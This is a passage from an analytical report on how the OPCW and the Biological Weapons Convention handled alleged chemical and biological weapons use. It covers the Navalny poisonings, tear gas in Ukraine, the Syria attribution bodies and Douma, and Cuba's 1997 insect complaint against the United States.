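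Russia asked for the name of a person who had accompanied Navalny on the flight to Berlin, and asked why Germany had not told it sooner about the request to the OPCW. It also asked how traces of a chemical had got onto a water bottle that one of Navalny's associates had obtained at the airport, and why Russian specialists could not see the formula of the alleged poison. Russia maintained that without answers it could neither confirm nor deny that there was evidence of a crime.

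The question about the formula had some merit, because Germany had refused to let the Secretariat give Russia the full report on Navalny, whereas members could read the chemical's structure in the classified Salisbury report. The other questions were mostly about what had happened to Navalny and his belongings on the way to Germany, rather than what Russian investigators had done about a suspected poisoning in Russia. Russia also still had samples from Omsk, which it could have sent to the designated laboratories.

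The Trench's *OPCW* reported that fifty-five members issued a joint statement on the case at the annual conference later that year. In March 2026, the Czech Republic (2026) told the Council that Russia had still provided no satisfactory information.

By then governments had acted on their own conclusions. *Statement of the European Union* (Attas, 2026) lists sanctions on fourteen Russians and one Russian entity over the 2020 poisoning of Navalny, and on four military intelligence officials over the Salisbury attack. Neither set of sanctions required an OPCW finding about who was responsible.

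### Epibatidine and Navalny's death

After Navalny returned to Russia, the authorities imprisoned him, and he died in custody on 16 February 2024. On 14 February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that tests of samples from his body had found epibatidine, a poison first found in South American frogs. According to Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026), the samples were smuggled out of Russia and independent laboratories in five countries identified the toxin.

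The finding came from national investigations, whereas the OPCW had supervised the sampling in 2020. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank that wants tougher action against Russia, urged the five states to request a technical assistance visit to verify their claim (FDD 2026). Designated laboratories could probably confirm whether the samples contained epibatidine. Checking the chain of custody would be harder, because explaining how the samples left Russia might endanger the people who took them out, or others.

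The five states alleged breaches of both the biological and the chemical weapons treaties but pursued the matter only under the chemical one. The Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) attributes this to the biological treaty's lack of a verification system. The states first wrote to the Director-General, then on 5 March requested clarification from Russia through the Executive Council under Article IX, paragraph 4.

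Russia had already denied the accusation in a February note. It also argued that the OPCW could not consider the case because epibatidine fell outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*.

The treaty's text contradicts that argument. Article II covers any chemical that can kill or harm people through its effect on life processes, "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". In a letter of 2 March, the Director-General confirmed that it made no difference whether a poison came from an animal or a laboratory. Schedule 1 includes two biological toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. Epibatidine is not on the list, but that is no defence, just as it was no defence for the unlisted Novichok in 2020. The biological treaty also covers toxins, but that overlap does not remove them from the chemical one.

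The Director-General answered the legal question without endorsing the accusation. He called epibatidine the toxin "reportedly identified" and left the case to the member states.

The accusation depends on circumstances as well as chemistry. Attas stressed that epibatidine does not occur naturally in Russia, but this carries limited weight because chemists have made it in laboratories since the 1990s while looking for new painkillers. It matters more that Navalny was in a Russian prison, where the authorities controlled who could reach him. Korczynski, speaking for Germany, went further and inferred that Russia had a second undeclared chemical weapons programme in addition to Novichok. One poisoning is weak evidence for a programme, especially if an ordinary laboratory made the toxin. The chemist Marc-Michael Blum suggested in Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey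 Navalny* that one probably did, and he doubted that an inspection in Russia would find anything.

Russia's ambassador blamed Western secret services, according to Korczynski. Russia's formal reply followed on 13 March, the last day of the Council's session (OPCW, *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation*, 2026). The Council made no finding on the poisoning and decided only to keep the matter under consideration (OPCW, *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council*, 2026).

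### Tear gas in Ukraine

CS is a tear gas that police may use for riot control but armies may not use as a method of warfare. Ukraine accuses Russian forces of using it to drive soldiers out of trenches into the open. Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine of using banned chemicals. The OPCW's evidence comes from three technical assistance visits, all made at Ukraine's request. Arms Control Today reported that the first visit followed the Ukrainian parliament's ratification of an immunities agreement.

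The best-documented incident happened near the village of Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region, on 20 September 2024. Border guards told investigators that they had heard a drone and then something hitting the ground in their trench. A soldier who went to look found a silver canister and noticed a pungent smell. His eyes watered for about five minutes and his nose was blocked for about 20. Officers told the unit to keep away until an investigation team arrived.

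Ukraine's security service collected the canister and two soil samples on 22 September and filmed the work. The Ukrainian authorities later gave these samples to the OPCW team. OPCW (2024) describes a three-day visit spent receiving evidence and interviewing witnesses, with no inspection of the trench. The team checked the seals, the paperwork, and the time and location data in the photographs and videos. It also looked at messages about the grenade on witnesses' phones. In four interviews, only the witness, the team and an interpreter were in the room.

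The team concluded that the Ukrainian experts had followed international standards and that the chain of custody was intact. Two designated laboratories found CS in the canister and in a dark patch of soil beside it. One also found a very small amount in a control sample taken about ten metres away. That sample was meant to represent uncontaminated soil, so the trace makes the comparison less reliable, although gas could have drifted along the trench.

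Russia's foreign ministry rejected the report because of what it called "highly questionable evidence collection practices", according to TASS's *OPCW technical secretariat involved in Kiev’s chemical provocation against Russia* (2024). The evidence is most obviously open to that criticism for the period of about 43 hours between the canister's discovery and its collection, when the record depends on Ukrainian soldiers' accounts. But the team interviewed witnesses and checked their messages against the official record, and it found nothing to suggest that anyone had planted the evidence.

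The later visits made it less likely that Illinka was an isolated case. In February 2025 OPCW (2025) reported CS in every grenade collected from dugouts at two Ukrainian positions, and in nearby soil and vegetation. In June OPCW (2025) reported CS in more grenades and, at very low levels, on the frame of a wrecked drone. None of these findings established who had used the gas. According to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, the Secretariat explained that its mandate "was never to look at where the grenades came from" but to determine whether they had been found on the front line.

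### Ukraine names the perpetrators

In November 2026 Ukraine circulated its own investigation of the Illinka attack to all members. Quell's *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* reported that the investigation cited a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel and concluded that Russian forces had dropped the grenade from a drone. UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results* reported that Ukraine also traced the munition to a Russian state arms manufacturer, and that such grenades went from there to a military arsenal and then to units at the front.

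The Secretariat gave expert support and, according to Ukraine's foreign ministry, confirmed that the investigation's procedures met OPCW standards. This agrees with the Secretariat's 2024 judgement on how the samples had been collected. Approving the methods did not mean that the OPCW endorsed Ukraine's conclusions. The OPCW said in its own statement on the new report that designated laboratories had confirmed CS in the samples, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*.

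| Question about Illinka | What the OPCW confirmed | What Ukraine concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Was CS present? | Yes, in the grenade and the soil beside it | Yes, citing the OPCW's laboratories |
| Was the chain of custody intact? | Yes, from collection onwards | Yes |
| How did the grenade reach the trench? | No finding; the team recorded witnesses' accounts of a drone | A drone dropped it |
| Who used it? | No finding | Russian military personnel |
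| Where did it come from? | No finding; the team recorded Cyrillic markings | A Russian state manufacturer, through a military arsenal |
| How many similar attacks have there been? | No total; CS found in several instances | More than 14,000 cases involving riot control agents or other toxic chemicals |

Ukraine's conclusions are plausible, and the video and supply trail add evidence that the OPCW's chemical analysis could not provide. But Ukraine is one side in the war, and independent investigators could not trace the supply back to the factory or arsenal without Russia's cooperation. The figure of 14,000 is also Ukraine's own count, and the three OPCW visits examined only a tiny fraction of those cases.

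Russia requested another technical assistance visit in July 2025. Eight months later the Secretariat was still discussing legal and technical questions with Russian diplomats, although it had published its findings on Illinka within two months of the attack. Russia can cite the delay as unequal treatment, but its first request had stalled over conditions that Britain and Germany had accepted.

In late November 2026, 34 states and the European Union called for the perpetrators in Ukraine to be identified through the OPCW. The Director-General had explained in March that the OPCW's members would have to approve its own system for naming perpetrators there before it could set one up. In a June 2018 decision, the members instructed the Secretariat to identify the users of chemical weapons in Syria. For other countries, the decision allows the Secretariat to lend technical expertise to a state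 investigating a suspected attack on its own territory, which is the help Ukraine received.

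## How was chemical weapons use in Syria investigated without a challenge inspection?

Syria is the only country where the OPCW has itself named the users of chemical weapons. President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, during a civil war and weeks after a sarin attack killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation destroyed, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Jakob's *Allegations of chemical weapons use in Syria* notes that chemical attacks continued after the declared programme was destroyed. The OPCW and the UN set up four bodies to deal with the attacks and the gaps in Syria's declaration, although the treaty already had a procedure for investigating use.

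### The procedure nobody requested

Part XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex sets out the procedure for investigating alleged use of chemical weapons. A member state can start an investigation under Article X if it believes it has been attacked, or under Article IX if it suspects another member. If the Director-General has not sent a team within 24 hours, he or she must explain the delay to the Executive Council.

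A Part XI investigation team has a right of access to any area the attack could have affected, and to hospitals and refugee camps. It can take whatever samples it considers necessary, interview victims, eyewitnesses and medical staff, and attend autopsies. Its final report is due 30 days after it returns to base. The report must describe any impurities or other laboratory findings that might identify where the weapon came from, so the investigation could help establish who was responsible without formally naming anyone.

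No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, according to Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Syria's government could have used Article X over attacks it blamed on rebels. Any other member could have used Article IX, but that would have meant formally accusing Syria. The Director-General instead sent missions on his own initiative, and these follow Part XI only as far as feasible, as the International Peace Institute (2017) explains. They could use Part XI's methods of sampling and interviewing but needed Syria's consent to enter the country.

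Members had another way to have a site in Syria inspected. When the Executive Council set the terms for eliminating Syria's chemical weapons programme in September 2013, it authorised the Secretariat to inspect any site that a member identified as part of that programme, unless the Director-General considered the inspection unwarranted. Bertha found no record that anyone used this power, and no document explaining why.

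| Body | Legal basis | Could it name culprits? | Standard of proof | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration Assessment Team (2014) | The Secretariat's duty to verify declarations | No | None for guilt; it assessed whether the declaration was accurate and complete | The Office of Special Missions took over its work in June 2025 |
| Fact-Finding Mission (2014) | The Director-General's general authority, with Syria's consent; later Council and Security Council decisions | No | "Reasonable grounds" in the final Douma report | Still investigating |
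| OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (2015) | Security Council resolution 2235 | Yes | Three grades of evidence: overwhelming, substantial and sufficient | Ended in November 2017 after Russian vetoes |
| Investigation and Identification Team (created after the June 2018 vote) | Decision of the Conference of the States Parties | Yes | "Reasonable grounds to believe" | Its investigations continue under the Office of Special Missions |

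### Checking what Syria had declared

Syria amended its first declaration four times in 2013 and 2014, which increased inspectors' doubts about it. The Declaration Assessment Team was supposed to help the government correct the declaration. The team mostly asked questions and held consultations, though it sometimes visited former weapons sites and took samples.

The OPCW team depended on the Syrian government for answers and visas. From 2021, Syria refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert, which delayed the next formal round of consultations until 2023. Of the 26 issues the Secretariat has raised since 2014, only seven had been resolved by May 2026, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

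According to the same report, the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared. This was an achievement, but the verification did not cover what Syria had left out of its declaration.

### Was a chemical used?

The Fact-Finding Mission began work in May 2014, after reports that helicopters were dropping chlorine on villages in northern Syria. As its legal basis, the Secretariat cited the Director-General's general authority to uphold the convention's object and purpose rather than a specific treaty provision. Syria agreed to the mission, which had no mandate to say who was responsible.

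Rebel-held areas were dangerous to enter even with Syria's consent. In late May 2014 attackers bombed and ambushed the mission's convoy on the way to Kafr Zita. Afterwards, the mission interviewed many witnesses outside Syria and accepted samples that other people had collected. This let it investigate places it could not reach, but it could not vouch for the samples' chain of custody before it received them.

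In June 2021 the Director-General told the Security Council that the mission had looked into 77 allegations and found that chemical weapons had definitely or probably been used in 17 cases. Most of the other allegations remained unconfirmed, which does not mean the mission found them false.

### Who used it?

The Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism in August 2015 to identify those responsible for attacks the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed. Russia voted for it. Bertha describes the mechanism as extremely conservative, with a high threshold for assigning blame. It named a culprit only when it graded its evidence "sufficient" or higher, and "sufficient" meant that the evidence was credible and reliable.

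In 2016 the mechanism blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State (ISIS) for one sulphur mustard attack. In October 2017 it blamed the government for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun that April, and ISIS for another mustard attack, at Umm Hawsh. Neither the mechanism nor the Fact-Finding Mission had visited Khan Shaykhun, which was in rebel territory. But the sarin's chemistry matched precursor from the stockpile Syria had surrendered, and samples the Syrian government supplied also contained sarin.

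Russia criticized the mechanism's methods and impartiality, particularly its investigators' failure to visit the site. It then vetoed three attempts to renew the mandate in October and November 2017. The lack of a site visit was a weakness, but Russia did not propose giving investigators a stronger right of entry, and ending the mandate left nobody to determine who was responsible for the attacks that followed.

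The OPCW's members filled the gap themselves in June 2018, when the Conference, where no state has a veto, adopted a British-proposed decision on Syria by 82 votes to 24. The decision led to the Investigation and Identification Team. Russia called the decision illegitimate, and members were still debating the OPCW's role in attribution in November 2025, when the Director-General described the history of that role to them in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025).

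The team investigates cases in which the Fact-Finding Mission has found that chemical weapons were used or likely used, and on which the Joint Investigative Mechanism did not report. Because Assad's government refused to deal with it, the team relied on samples, witness accounts, flight data and munition remnants obtained elsewhere. In its first report, in April 2020, it found that the Syrian air force had attacked Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. In later reports, it blamed government forces for chlorine attacks at Kafr Zita in 2016 and at Saraqib and Douma in 2018, and ISIS for a mustard attack at Marea in 2015.

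The team bases its findings on "reasonable grounds to believe", a common standard among international fact-finding bodies. The team is not a court, and this standard is lower than the one a criminal court needs to convict. The OPCW preserves its evidence for a separate UN body, created in 2016, that helps prosecutors build cases against individuals.

### Douma, April 2018

The Douma investigation is the most disputed of these investigations. On the evening of 7 April 2018, near the end of a government offensive against the rebel-held town, dozens of people died in a residential building with a yellow gas cylinder on its roof. A second cylinder lay on a bed in a nearby building. Rebel groups surrendered the town soon afterwards, so government forces and Russian military police controlled both sites before any inspector saw them. On 14 April the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian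 facilities in response to the deaths.

The Director-General sent the Fact-Finding Mission without waiting for a member's request. It reached Damascus about a week after the attack but could not enter Douma until 21 April, nearly a week later. Syrian and Russian officials had said the town was unsafe, and a UN security team that went ahead came under fire. By the time the inspectors entered, the dead were buried, and the mission never examined the bodies.

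The fact-finding mission inspected both buildings, took samples, and interviewed witnesses in Damascus and abroad. In its interim report, which the United Nations (2018) circulated to the Security Council, it reported finding no nerve agent but several chlorinated organic chemicals. In its final report, issued in March 2019, almost 11 months after the attack, it found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, probably chlorine gas. Outside engineers had concluded that the damage was consistent with cylinders falling from the air.

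Two former inspectors disagreed. Ian Henderson, an engineer, concluded in an internal assessment, leaked in May 2019, that someone had more likely placed both cylinders by hand. Rebels held the buildings at the time, so his conclusion implied that they had staged the attack. The other inspector, a chemist, complained by email in June 2018 that a draft of the interim report overstated the evidence for chlorine, because the chlorinated compounds were present only in traces and could have had other sources. WikiLeaks published the email in November 2019. Russia and Syria cited both men as proof that the OPCW had suppressed evidence.

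The OPCW replied in February 2020, after an inquiry into the leaks. It said that Henderson had not been a member of the Fact-Finding Mission and had worked without all its evidence. The second inspector had belonged to the mission but never entered Douma, and he left the OPCW in August 2018, before most of the analysis was done. The Director-General stood by the final report. These points help explain why the two men might have reached different conclusions, but they do not address Henderson's engineering argument. The OPCW also weakened its position by publishing too little of its technical work for outsiders to settle the dispute.

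The Investigation and Identification Team reviewed 70 samples and 66 witness statements, and commissioned new modelling of how the cylinders had hit the buildings. In January 2023 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, and that chlorine from one of them had killed 43 people, whom the team identified by name. It also investigated the theory that the attack was staged, and found no concrete evidence to support it.

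That report is much stronger than the 2019 one because it connects the chemical evidence with the damage, the deaths and the helicopter's movements. Some doubt remains about the site, which inspectors reached two weeks late. A formal request under Part XI would have given them a clearer right to enter, but it would not have stopped the shooting. The treaty also lets a team wait until an area is safe.

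### Suspension and restoration

The findings on Ltamenah led to the OPCW's strongest action against Syria. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Assad's government 90 days to declare the facilities behind the three attacks and all its remaining chemical weapons, and to resolve the outstanding issues in its declaration, but the government did none of these.

The Conference suspended Syria's rights in April 2021 by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Votes to Suspend Syria's Rights* reported. China, Iran and Russia were among the 15 opposed. Syria completed none of the measures before Assad fell in December 2024, so the suspension expressed members' disapproval but did not change the government's conduct.

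The suspension was meant to last until Syria had completed all three measures. The Conference relaxed that condition for the new government of Ahmed al-Sharaa in *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (OPCW, 2025), which let the Council restore the rights in light of whatever progress Syria had made and stated that this set no precedent. In May 2026 the Secretariat recorded that Syria had still completed none of the measures. The Council nevertheless restored the rights by consensus on 9 July, on a proposal from Qatar that 66 other members co-sponsored, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (2026).

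### What inspectors found after Assad

The Syrian government now wanted the programme found. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the Secretariat had information pointing to more than 100 others. Its teams began visiting them in March 2025 and had reached more than 20 by May 2026. They interviewed people who had worked on the programme and copied thousands of pages of records. Samples from corroded, buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents.

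The work was slow even with the government's help. In the Aleppo area, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site after Syria had reported them to the Secretariat, and the army opened an investigation. OPCW staff had to leave the country in March 2026 because of the regional war. Israel had bombed known chemical weapons sites after Assad's fall to keep the weapons from extremists. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, counted those strikes among the obstacles to tracing what was left.

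The largest find came in May 2026, at undeclared locations in the northern coastal and central areas. The searchers located more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with ingredients for sarin, according to Hit 96.7's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons programme recovered*. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that the bombs were of the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and that the rockets matched those fired at Ghouta.

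This supports the earlier attributions, since investigators had blamed the government for the 2017 attacks based partly on bomb fragments, years before anyone could search its stores. It doesn't prove who ordered or carried out any particular attack. Russia's delegate told the Security Council in June that the OPCW was rushing to assign blame and that the findings needed careful verification, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*.

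Syria added the find to its declaration in June, along with a production facility, two storage facilities and a chemical used to make nerve agents. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that OPCW inspectors checked the stored items against the new declaration in August and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). It was the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014. The bombs were empty, so no chemical agent was destroyed with them.

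The search continues. In early November a team identified what was probably equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). Assad's government had hidden or destroyed many records, and Katoub does not expect Syria ever to be able to produce a completely accurate declaration.

The discoveries show that the Secretariat was right to refuse to certify Assad's declaration. More than a decade of questioning had established that the declaration was incomplete but had not led inspectors to the bombs, which they found 14 months after the site visits began. The new government supplied documents, witnesses and its own search teams as well as access, so access alone does not explain why inspectors succeeded.

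A challenge inspection under Assad would have given inspectors access, but not the rest of that help. The requesting state would have had to pick the right place from more than 100 possibilities, and the government could easily have moved empty bombs by lorry in the four and a half days before it had to let inspectors in. The bombs found in May may also not have been at the same sites in, say, 2018. An inspection might have caught the government moving them or forced it to refuse access openly, but it might equally have found an empty warehouse and produced a clean report while the bombs were somewhere else.

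## What happened when Cuba and Russia used the Biological Weapons Convention's complaint procedures?

A state that accuses another of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention can get a hearing, but the convention has no inspectors like those a treaty organisation sent to Syria. Two governments have asked for a hearing. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of dropping crop-eating insects on the island from a plane, and in 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of illegal weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories.

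### Two short articles and what members added

Under Article V, members promise to consult one another and cooperate in solving "any problems" that arise under the convention, if necessary through "appropriate international procedures" of the United Nations. The article does not mention a deadline or a meeting. A complaint to the Security Council under Article VI should include all possible evidence. Members must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts, and the Council must tell them the results.

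UN Library Geneva describes how members developed the procedures under Article V at their review conferences, held about every five years. The first conference, in 1980, recognised every member's right to request a consultative meeting of experts, open to all members. The second, in 1986, asked members to cooperate with such a meeting and allowed requests for specialised assistance through the UN. The third, in 1991, set a timetable. A member sends its request to the depositaries, the three governments that keep the treaty's official records (Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). They must inform the other members immediately, hold an informal meeting within 30 days to settle the arrangements, and open the formal meeting within 60 days of the request. The states that attend share the cost.

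Under these additions, states have a right to ask for clarification, and the accused state has a duty to answer. According to The Trench (2022), a research site run by the arms control specialist Jean Pascal Zanders, the idea of "clarification" came from the review conferences and does not appear in the treaty's text. The conferences have repeatedly said that an accused state should give a specific and timely response.

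The right to request specialised assistance is potentially the most useful addition. *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations* (2022), published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that such a request is not subject to a Security Council veto. A meeting could therefore call in outside scientists even if the accused state were a permanent member of the Council. It would normally need consensus, but the rules allow a special-majority vote if 48 hours of further talks fail to produce one. Neither Cuba's meeting nor Russia's called in any scientists.

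Before 1997, governments had used Article V only for bilateral consultations. The United States, for instance, consulted the Soviet Union about a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. UNIDIR judges that such exchanges had limited success. Zanders and Hart record in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* that Cuba's complaint was the first to use the multilateral procedure.

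### A crop duster over Matanzas

At 10.08 a.m. on 21 October 1996, the crew of a Cuban airliner flying south of the resort of Varadero saw a small single-engine plane about 1,000 feet above them. It seemed to be releasing a white or greyish mist in about seven bursts. The plane was an S2R crop duster that the US State Department used to destroy drug crops, and Cuba had given it permission to cross the island. A Cuban air traffic controller asked the S2R's pilot whether he had a technical problem, and the pilot said no.

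Accounts of the case give different destinations for the plane, but the official statements together indicate that it crossed Cuba on the first stage of a longer trip to Colombia. The Independent reported that it was going to Colombia, whereas Cuba's complaint names Grand Cayman. Rodríguez Parrilla (1997), in *Letter dated 26 June 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Cuba*, describes a flight from Cocoa Beach in Florida to Grand Cayman. The American chargé d'affaires in Dublin, Butler, wrote in *US Policy On Cuba* that the plane was travelling to Bogotá via Grand Cayman.

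On 18 December 1996, workers found insects on potato plants at the Lenin State Horticultural Farm in Matanzas province. In February 1997 Cuba's quarantine laboratory identified them as *Thrips palmi*, a tiny Asian insect that attacks most crops and can carry plant viruses. It was the first record of the species in Cuba. By August it had infested about 9,000 hectares of fruit and vegetables, according to *Further details on Thrips palmi in Cuba* (1997), a bulletin from the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization.

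Cuba first complained to Washington privately, on 26 December. The United States replied on 12 February that the pilot had noticed the airliner below him, was not sure its crew had seen him, and had used a smoke generator to show where he was. Cuba did not accept this explanation. In March it informed the UN Secretary-General of the infestation and asked the Food and Agriculture Organization for help fighting it.

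Cuba publicly alleged "biological aggression" in a diplomatic note, which the UN circulated as *Note verbale dated 28 April 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Cuba*. The US State Department dismissed the allegation on 6 May as deliberate disinformation. Cuba put its case to the UN Disarmament Commission a week later, without result, and sent the Secretary-General a technical rebuttal of the American account in June. On 30 June it asked Russia, as a depositary of the convention, to convene a consultative meeting.

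### How strong was the evidence about the insects?

Cuba based its case on when and where the insects appeared. Its specialists found the most insects at the Lenin farm, which they took to be the source of the outbreak. They estimated that three or four generations had passed by 18 December. A generation takes 15 to 21 days, so they put the start of the infestation at about 21 October, the day of the flight. They also calculated that insects from the plane would most likely have landed within 15 to 25 kilometres of its route, and said that the first outbreaks were inside this zone.

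The dating is less precise than Cuba suggested. By Cuba's figures, three generations could take as little as 45 days and four could take as many as 84, so the insects could have arrived at any time from late September to early November. The flight falls within that period, but an infested shipment of plants could also have brought the insects then.

Another difficulty is that the potatoes were planted after the alleged release. The annex to Cuba's note, which The Militant reprinted, says that the farm planted them 38 days before the discovery, or around 10 November. Insects released on 21 October would have had to live on something else for almost three weeks. *Thrips palmi* also feeds on weeds, so they could have survived, but the annex does not identify any earlier host plants.

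Cuba acknowledged that the insect had been spreading in the Caribbean since 1985 and had reached Haiti, the Dominican Republic and Jamaica. It argued that a natural invasion would therefore have begun in eastern Cuba, the part closest to those countries, rather than more than 600 kilometres away in Matanzas. This was probably Cuba's best point. When it complained in April, it had found no insects in its central or eastern provinces.

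But the insect had already crossed open sea to reach other islands. EPPO's *Thrips palmi in Caribbean* (1989) records that it was identified in Puerto Rico in January 1987 and then officially reported from Martinique, Guadeloupe and Trinidad. American inspectors had also intercepted it on vegetables from the Dominican Republic. Michael Parrella, an entomologist at the University of California, Davis, told the Los Angeles Times that it often reaches new areas on plant material and even in hurricanes. According to Cuba's own annex, it spreads mostly when people move seedlings, fruit or soil. An insect that arrives in cargo can appear wherever the cargo is unloaded, so its absence from eastern Cuba is only weak evidence against an accidental introduction.

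The microbiologist Raymond Zilinskas later examined 12 Cuban allegations of American biological attacks, including this one. Tamayo reported in the Miami Herald that Zilinskas thought the most likely explanation for all of them was natural causes or accidental introduction through trade and other human activity. Zilinskas worked from published material without visiting Cuba, and he accepted that nobody could disprove the charges. But he found that Cuba had never published the most basic scientific data behind them.

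### What came out of the plane?

The United States said that the mist was smoke and that the pesticide tanks held extra fuel for the long flight, which would have left no room for insects. A spokesman in Geneva told the Los Angeles Times that the plane carried no spraying equipment, but Cuba maintained that the plane had separate systems for releasing liquids and solids.

In his letter, Rodríguez Parrilla disputed the American account. He wrote that international aviation rules did not mention smoke as a way to signal a plane's position, and that the aviation reference works Cuba had consulted did not list a smoke generator as standard equipment on this model. He added that the American pilot had not reported the encounter to the air traffic controller, who was responsible for keeping the two planes apart. He also disputed the need for extra fuel, since the plane's main tanks held enough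 for about six and a half hours and the flight to Grand Cayman took five and a half.

These objections raise reasonable doubts about the smoke but do not rule it out. A crop duster flown abroad for government work might have equipment that the standard model lacks, and a pilot crossing the sea might want more than an hour's fuel in reserve. The plane's height also weakened Cuba's case. At about 10,000 feet, it was much too high for ordinary crop spraying. Cuba conceded that this height was not ideal for releasing insects, but replied that American experiments had dropped biological agents from even higher and that the larvae were hardy.

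Even if the pilot's explanation was false, that would not show he had released insects. Examining the aircraft could have established whether it had a smoke generator and whether its spraying system could have released live insects. Zanders notes that Cuba apparently never challenged the United States to show that the system could not do this, and that the United States did not address the question in its presentations.

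### Three days in Geneva

The formal meeting opened on 25 August 1997, 56 days after Cuba's request. British ambassador Ian Soutar chaired the meeting, which was closed to the public. Contemporary accounts put attendance at 74 or 75 members, but the official record, *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (BWC States Parties, 1997), lists 81.

Some governments doubted that the convention covered insects that damage crops by eating them. A British draft of 1969 had mentioned "infestation", but the word disappeared during the negotiations. The doubters, who included the United States, agreed to hear Cuba's case without accepting that the treaty applied, which let the meeting go ahead but left this basic legal question open.

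At the meeting, Cuba and the United States each had 30 minutes to present their arguments, then made further statements before other members spoke. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Cuba Accuses U.S. of Waging Bug Warfare*, Cuba's deputy foreign minister, María de los Angeles Flores, told reporters that her government wanted an international investigation. Cuba asked the meeting to create a way to investigate its suspicions. The United States objected that it had already supplied enough facts to dispel them, and the meeting took no action on the request.

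Members could not even agree whether the consultation was complete. Some said they had not had time to resolve everything, while others held that members had met their duty to consult simply by holding the meeting. As a compromise, the members invited written observations by 27 September, including comments from technical experts. Soutar and his vice-chairs were to consider these and report to all members by the end of the year.

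The official report lists vice-chairs from Brazil, Canada, Iran, the Netherlands, Nigeria and Russia, who made a group of seven with the British chair. Tamayo describes a "10-nation review panel" with eight Western members, but he was probably counting states that sent in written observations. The actual group included governments friendly to each side, and a panel with eight Western members would have looked much less impartial.

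As the meeting ended, Schlein (1997) reported for Voice of America in *Cuba / US Biological* that delegates saw no need for a field investigation at that time. Soutar told reporters it was clear that an American plane had flown over Cuba on the date alleged and that Cuba had a considerable infestation. The meeting had found no direct causal link between the two. According to the CBW Conventions Bulletin (1997), Flores nevertheless said that she was satisfied with how members had handled the complaint and expected them to investigate it further.

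### Why the December report reached no conclusion

Twelve members sent observations according to The Trench, or 13 according to UNIDIR. Drawing on an analysis by Jonathan Tucker, Lentzos and Littlewood (2022) report that eight members, including Canada, saw no link between the flight and the infestation. China and Vietnam said they could not decide, and only North Korea supported Cuba. The eight were mostly American allies, so their scepticism was predictable, but two communist governments also declined to endorse Cuba's accusation.

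The United States and Cuba then commented on the observations. Soutar's group met three times between October and December. On 15 December he wrote to all members that "it has not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion". He cited the subject's technical complexity and the time that had passed. Lentzos and Littlewood add that the group lacked detailed information.

Much of that information was missing because nobody had gone to collect it. The observations were mainly comments on documents that Cuba and the United States had supplied. An independent laboratory could have compared the insects' genes with those of populations elsewhere in the Caribbean, which might have shown where the insects came from. Neither government asked for such a test or sought help from the World Meteorological Organization, which might have assessed whether insects released at that height would have landed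 near the farm.

The delay also made an investigation harder. The meeting opened ten months after the flight, when the insects had spread through several provinces. Soutar wrote his letter almost 14 months after the flight.

The members examined documents in Geneva and sent nobody to Cuba, so Human Rights Watch was generous in calling this their first investigation of an alleged biological attack. Cuba could have asked the Secretary-General to investigate, or complained under Article VI to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. It did neither, and the dispute faded.

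### Russia's accusation against the laboratories in Ukraine

Russia's complaint was about laboratory research rather than an attack. The United States had funded and equipped dozens of Ukrainian laboratories for disease surveillance and research on human and animal health, under a programme that grew out of efforts to secure Soviet weapons after 1991. Russia had been making accusations about similar programmes in former Soviet republics since at least the early 2000s. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it claimed that the laboratories were part of an American weapons programme and cited them as one reason for the war.

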